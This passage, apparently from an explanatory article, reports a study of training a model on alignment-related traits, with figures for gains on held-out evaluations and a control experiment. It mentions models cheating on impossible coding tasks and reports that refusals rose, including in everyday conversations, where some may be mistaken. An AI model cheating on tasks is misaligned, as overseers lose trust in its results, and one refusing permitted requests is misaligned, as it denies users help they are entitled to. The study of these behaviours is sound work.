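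The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers hadn't used for training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. A version trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, for example, rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

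In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. Training on difficult situations wasn't enough without criteria that rewarded the right behaviour in them. This suggests that a developer who selected only forum threads about harm would still have trouble if voters there rewarded whichever answer was most useful to the person asking. The control tests this only indirectly, because it used a general helpfulness score rather than votes.

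The training also made the model more cautious. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, many of which contain requests that a model should refuse, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The researchers don't report how many of the extra everyday refusals were mistakes. The extra refusals don't explain all the gains, because when neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. Many of the evaluations were OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't fully check the results.

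The researchers used synthetic data and chose the traits from recurring concerns in alignment research, so they set almost all of this target themselves. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that their list isn't complete or definitive, and that public deliberation and democratic input should help decide which values AI systems embody. Participants could use community-aware models and extracted principles to see where groups already agree, and they could still reject what most voters had rewarded.
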